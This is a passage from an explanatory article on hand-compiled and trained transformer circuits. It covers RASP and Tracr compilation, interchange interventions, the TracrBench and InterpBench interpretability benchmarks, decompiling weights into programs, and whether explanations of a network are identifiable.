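On 1,200 problems with six-digit numbers, the two models got 99.2% and 100% of the arithmetic right, compared with 42% and 62% for LoRA trained on 12,800 examples. Attempts to free up directions in the original width either failed at arithmetic or damaged the model's language abilities. Sah, an independent researcher, made these measurements himself.

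### Training a network that a compiler can use

The network placed inside a host model can also be a trained one. Two earlier projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, compiled a processor into extra layers of a Qwen model. According to *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026), QwenPU can run a tiny story-writing language model as a C program, but the host needs about 25,000 tokens to produce each character of the story. *LM²* instead compiles a story model's calculations into 40 layers in front of a small Qwen model, so each character takes one token.

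This works because Chawla and Dhiman trained the story model under the host's numerical limits. The host uses bfloat16, which represents every whole number from $-256$ to 256 exactly, but not every whole number outside that range. Each hidden unit therefore applies a step test, built from two ReLU units as before, to a whole-number sum. Whole-number weights from $-7$ to 7 in the first layer and from $-1$ to 1 in the later ones, with at most 500 nonzero inputs per unit, keep every sum in a usable range. A step has no slope that training could follow, so they use a straight-through estimator, which computes the actual step but treats it as a sloping line near the threshold when computing the gradient. Training took 73 minutes on one graphics card.

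On ordinary text, the added layers output exactly zero. While the model writes a story, special tokens stand for the characters and a flag makes the host's own layers contribute nothing. In the tested runs, the merged model wrote the same characters as a separate whole-number version of the story model. The restrictions make the story model somewhat worse at predicting new text. It uses 1.145 bits per character, compared with 0.894 for the model that QwenPU runs (lower is better). The merged file is 18.1 gigabytes, about twelve times the space the host's own weights need.

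### Small edits to what training has built

If a trained network already has most of a skill, changing a few weights may be enough to complete it. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs that read a trained network's weights and change some of them. One network was a transformer trained on SCAN, a benchmark that tests translating commands into actions. It had seen "jump" only by itself in training, and it got none of the longer commands with "jump" right. The program moved the embedding of "jump" to the average of those of "walk", "look" and "run", and added an output row for the new action. With these 257 weights changed, the network got 99.8% of the longer "jump" commands right and still handled the old commands. Fine-tuning on commands generated from SCAN's grammar reached 99.6% but changed 152,718 weights.

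The edit is small because the transformer had already learned to combine the other verbs. Larger repairs are harder. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested language models on *WeightBench*, a set of 42 tasks. The strongest could write small game-playing networks, but none repaired a language model nearly as well as gradient fitting did.

Weight edits are also specific to the network they were made for. Li and colleagues had Claude write ten programs that make image-recognition transformers more robust to noise or low contrast. One program finds units that are almost inactive on clean images and rewrites them to detect and subtract the noise. On five separately trained transformers, the programs kept on average between 83% and 110% of the original gain, because they measured each network afresh. Copying the changed weights from one network to another gave almost no gain.

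## What hand-built circuits show about the mechanisms of trained models

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could happen (a how-possibly explanation) and explaining how it does happen. A construction, such as the paper sorter, shows only how a transformer could do a task.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Paul Smolensky and his colleagues programmed a modified transformer by hand to pick up a pattern from a single example in the prompt, even when the symbols mean nothing. If the prompt shows that "GBq3 x" becomes "x x", the network turns "GBq3 a" into "a a". They write that researchers cannot yet explain how trained language models do this, partly because they have few hypotheses precise enough to test. Smolensky and his colleagues offer their construction as a source of such hypotheses.

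### Testing a construction against a trained network

A hand-built circuit can be used to predict how a trained model will respond when someone changes its intermediate values. In the RASP sorter, the first layer works out each token's place in the sorted list, and the second layer moves the tokens there. Counting from 0, the places for the list 8, 3, 5 are 2, 0, 1, and the places for 3, 8, 5 are 0, 2, 1. Suppose a researcher runs a trained sorter on 8, 3, 5 but replaces the output of its first attention layer with the output from a run on 3, 8, 5. If the network works like the program, it will send the 8 to place 0, the 3 to place 2 and the 5 to place 1, so it will output 8, 5, 3 instead of the correct 3, 5, 8.

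Researchers call this an interchange intervention. It tests more than removing components does. A common check is to disable everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the network still performs the task. If it does, the circuit is sufficient, but its parts may not do what the researcher thinks. The result also depends on whether the researcher disables a component by setting its output to zero, to its average or to its value on another input.

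In a network trained on modular addition, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of most hidden units with formulas, and the network kept working. Lindner and colleagues propose using compiled components for such replacements more generally. If researchers can swap a compiled part into a trained network without changing its behaviour, they have probably understood the part it replaces.

### Compiled models as test cases

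Interpretability methods that search for circuits automatically are hard to check on trained language models, because nobody knows the true circuits. They can be checked on compiled models, whose workings are known.

Getting enough such models is difficult. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights. GPT-4 drafted all of them but got only 49 right, so the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand. Each program had to pass five checks, including a comparison of the compiled transformer's output with the correct answer on 1,000 inputs. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, the longest uses 43, and the largest compiled transformer has 2.7 million parameters. *TracrBench* provides these transformers as test cases for interpretability methods but doesn't run any method on them.

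Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) did run several in *InterpBench*, though not directly on compiled weights. Compiled weights look very unlike trained ones, so the team used gradient descent to train new transformers that kept the compiled network's circuit.

Their method pairs each attention head and feed-forward layer of the compiled network $C$ with one in the new network $T$, which has additional heads that belong to no circuit. Write $C(b;\,V\leftarrow s)$ for the output on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training minimizes

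$$\mathrm{Loss}\big(C(b;\,V\leftarrow s),\;T(b;\,V'\leftarrow s)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\;T(b;\,U\leftarrow s)\big),$$

where $V'$ is the partner of $V$, $U$ is any component without a partner, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for $b$. The left-hand loss makes swaps in the two networks have the same effect. The right-hand one makes swaps in the spare components have no effect.

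An earlier version of the method used only the left-hand loss, which doesn't stop spare components from affecting the output. Suppose the network should compute $3x+2$, and the paired component does so. Two spare components could add $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. The network would then always be right and pass every swap of the paired component, but a swap in one spare component would change the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the right-hand loss, spare components affected the answers. When they included it, only the circuit's own components did.

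The one exception was that setting some spare components to zero, instead of swapping or averaging them, changed the output. This may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct. But many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable, so the output may have changed only because zero is an unnatural value.

### What the search methods found

Gupta and colleagues then ran five methods on 16 of these networks and scored how well each one ranked the true connections above the false ones. The best were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and a method that estimates each connection's effect by averaging gradients over several steps. Their scores did not differ significantly. A simpler version of the gradient method did poorly. Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over components, was clearly worse than ACDC. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen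 Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, on a few tasks whose circuits people had mostly worked out by hand, had found ACDC and Subnetwork Probing about equally good.

ACDC didn't win everywhere. On one task, every method except the simple gradient one beat it, and Gupta and colleagues don't know why.

The gradient-based methods may have scored poorly partly because of the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Ordinary networks aren't trained this way, so the methods may do better on them than the ranking suggests.

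### Are compiled weights too clean?

The main objection to testing interpretability methods on compiled models is that their weights are too easy to read. A method could succeed on a compiled model because the model's features don't overlap, then fail on a trained network that stores many features in superposition.

Thurnherr and Scheurer concede that a method that can interpret compiled weights may not work on trained ones. But they argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. Compiled models would then be suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues similarly call success on compiled models a minimum bar.

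I find this only partly convincing. A method may rely on a property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack, such as useful gradients. Its failure on a compiled model is then weak evidence of how it performs on trained ones. The small gradients in InterpBench are a mild example, and Lehmann's written networks, in which many units had zero slope, are an extreme one.

Another response is to make the test models more realistic. Compressing a compiled network does this to some extent, but it leaves idle components at zero, and in the sorting example it changed how the network stored a variable. InterpBench does more to address the complaint about sparsity. On the task of computing letter fractions, the weights in one layer of its network were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. Its circuits also seem harder to find than those in the compiled originals. But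 the benchmark does less to address the complaint about superposition. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that each network performs a single small task and has too few features to show superposition, so they didn't test sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for separating overlapping features.

Networks written by language models show how much clean weights can differ from trained ones. Goworek and colleagues gave two language models a Breakout-playing network written by GPT-6 Astra. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both translated it into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. They did the same for three weaker written networks, reproducing their flaws.

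With trained networks of the same shape, Astra recovered much less. It worked out where objects appear on the board in three new games, including the nine holes of Whac-A-Mole, but mostly missed how the games work. It wrongly concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to choose the "do nothing" action. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Astra had only the raw numbers and no tools for the trained networks. Still, Goworek and colleagues say that the relevance of written networks to normally trained ones has yet to be established.

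### From weights back to programs

The decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* is a transformer that Thurnherr and Riesen trained on about 533,000 pairs of random programs and compiled weights. It receives each weight matrix as one token and writes the program line by line. On 1,000 new networks, they measured its success in two ways:

| How the decompiler writes | Identical program | Program with the same behaviour | Program that compiles |
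|---|---|---|---|
| Given the correct program up to each point | 30% | 41% | 60% |
| From its own previous output | 26% | 73% | 91% |

The paper's headline figures, over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent, come from different rows. The second row is the realistic one, because someone decompiling an unknown network doesn't have the correct program.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler only on models compiled from programs of 5 to 12 lines. The decompiler has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and they don't expect it to work on ordinary trained weights, which are dense and unstructured. Even the recovered programs can take a person several minutes to understand.

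### Transformers trained to be readable

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) avoid messy weights by restricting the network before training. Its residual stream holds separate named variables. An attention head either copies a value from one matching position or adds up the values from all matching positions, and a feed-forward layer is a lookup table. Each choice starts as a soft mixture of options, which training gradually sharpens until only one remains. The finished network converts directly into Python code.

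Readable code doesn't guarantee correct code. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such networks on nine tasks and counted how many complete answers were right, not just how many individual tokens:

| Task | Tokens right | Complete answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |
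| Addition with index hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |

Even the perfect histogram score was misleading. Given seven 4s, the program answered 6 at every position, although such inputs were within the range allowed in training. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had 7 as an answer. Lee and colleagues then ran a second network of the same type on all 335,922 possible inputs and found 42 errors, each on a list in which some number appeared six or seven times. A test that sampled these inputs uniformly would find an error only about once in 8,000 tries. After they added training examples with high counts, five retrained networks got every input right.

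The frequency-ranking program was harder to understand. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program output 4, 4, 1. One of its heads correctly counted four 4s. The output step multiplied that count by learned weights, which lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 and that of 4 by only 1.4, so 4 scored highest again. Lee and colleagues could read every line of the program and trace this answer exactly, but they could not recover the overall ranking algorithm.

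The extracted program may also differ from the network that training produced. At one point in training on addition, the network with soft choices got 90.5% of sums right, while the program extracted from it got 14.2%. Because the restrictions influence what training can find, the program also doesn't show what an ordinary transformer would have learned.

### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

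In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) study small transformers trained in the standard way. They ask whether the transformers that succeed on longer inputs really contain short programs. Huang also led the earlier work on C-RASP and length generalization.

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the network as a RASP-like program that computes the same thing. Each path from the input through the layers becomes a variable expressed in terms of tokens and positions, so the width of the network no longer matters. This step works only if layer normalization can be replaced by a fixed linear operation. The program is enormous because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A second step removes every part whose removal barely affects the output and, where possible, replaces learned tables with simple ones such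 as "key equals query". They count the simplified program as a success if, on at least 90% of inputs, its predictions match the network's at every scored position.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the program obtained from a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the program from a four-layer network had 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same three steps: average the tokens, use the averages as scores, and output the token with the highest score.

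The trained sorting network, like the hand-set sorter, searches for the smallest number larger than the current one. Its attention scores fall off less steeply than the hand-set scores, so the head returns a mixture, and a feed-forward step picks the largest entry. When no larger number is left, attention spreads out, and the feed-forward step turns the resulting mixture into the end-of-sequence token. For copying strings of distinct tokens, the method extracted the program that Zhou and colleagues had proposed, which finds the current token's earlier occurrence and outputs the token after it.

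The method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks that a network had learned to solve at longer lengths, and on 9 of 14 formal languages. It failed on all three algorithmic tasks and all three languages where the networks did not generalize.

This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between attention maps, because the pruning step intervenes on the network, but it has limits. Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of at most 50 tokens and measured agreement between program and network on inputs of up to 150. If a network fails on long inputs, its program has to reproduce its mistakes there, which may be harder than reproducing correct answers. Huang and colleagues interpret the method's failures on such networks as a sign that no short program exists in them. That may be right, but the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalize, and the paper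 acknowledges that it can miss a short program that exists. The method also refits some parts of the network, so the final program is partly an approximation optimized to agree with the network.

### Do two networks share an algorithm?

Determining whether two networks work the same way may be easier than explaining how either works. Sun and Toneva take this approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

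To test this, they make variants of each network by altering components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether each variant's internal activations are closer to its parent's or to the other network's. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other. The score is 1 if the parent is closer only half the time, which means the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure, and 0 if the parent is always closer.

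The score was calibrated on six hand-coded transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. InterpBench's training method produced 100 variants of each. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting methods scored 0.01 against counting methods.

On a task in which language models must complete a sentence with the right person's name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, but 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier circuit analyses had also shown that the families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva needed those analyses to know which components they could safely alter, so their test doesn't yet replace them. They also compared the hand-coded networks only with each other. Comparing a hand-coded network with one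 trained from scratch on the same task would test the construction more directly.

### Several explanations for one network

According to Sun and Toneva, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that the usual methods of explaining a network do not identify a single explanation. A circuit can fit several algorithms, and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. This identifiability problem arises whether researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for matching parts or start with the parts and then interpret them.

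If two heads fetch the same token and the network works as long as one of them is intact, a circuit with either head alone passes the sufficiency test. A search for the smallest circuit will return one of these two circuits more or less arbitrarily. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, changing the penalty on program size could give a different program for the same network, although the programs were often similar.

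One circuit can also have two descriptions. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler once wrote "absolute value of $x$" where the original program had "$x$ if positive, otherwise 0". The two programs always gave the same result because $x$ was a count, which is never negative. They also point out that two different programs may compile to identical weights, in which case nobody could tell from the weights which program was the original.

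Finding the expected circuit in a trained model is weak evidence if other explanations would have produced the same finding. By Bayes' rule, a finding multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If an attention pattern is certain under the hand-built construction and 80% likely under a rival algorithm, seeing it raises the odds in favor of the construction by a factor of only 1.25. In bracket matching, many attention patterns are compatible with correct answers, so the presence or absence of a stack-like pattern is limited evidence. With one linear attention layer, there are few alternatives to gradient descent, so a close match is stronger evidence than it would be in a deep network with softmax.

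To tell which of two algorithms a network uses, researchers need a test on which the algorithms give different results. For modular addition, the clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers, but with different confidence when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle. For sorting, one alternative to the RASP program is the method that the one-layer networks of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav seem to have learned, which counts how often each number occurs and ignores the order. Swapping activations from a run on 3, 8, 5 into a run on 8, 3, 5 distinguishes the two methods. Both lists contain the same numbers, so a network that sorts from counts would still output 3, 5, 8, while a network that computes each number's place, as the RASP program does, would output 8, 5, 3. Deleting the first attention layer would break both networks, so it could not distinguish them.
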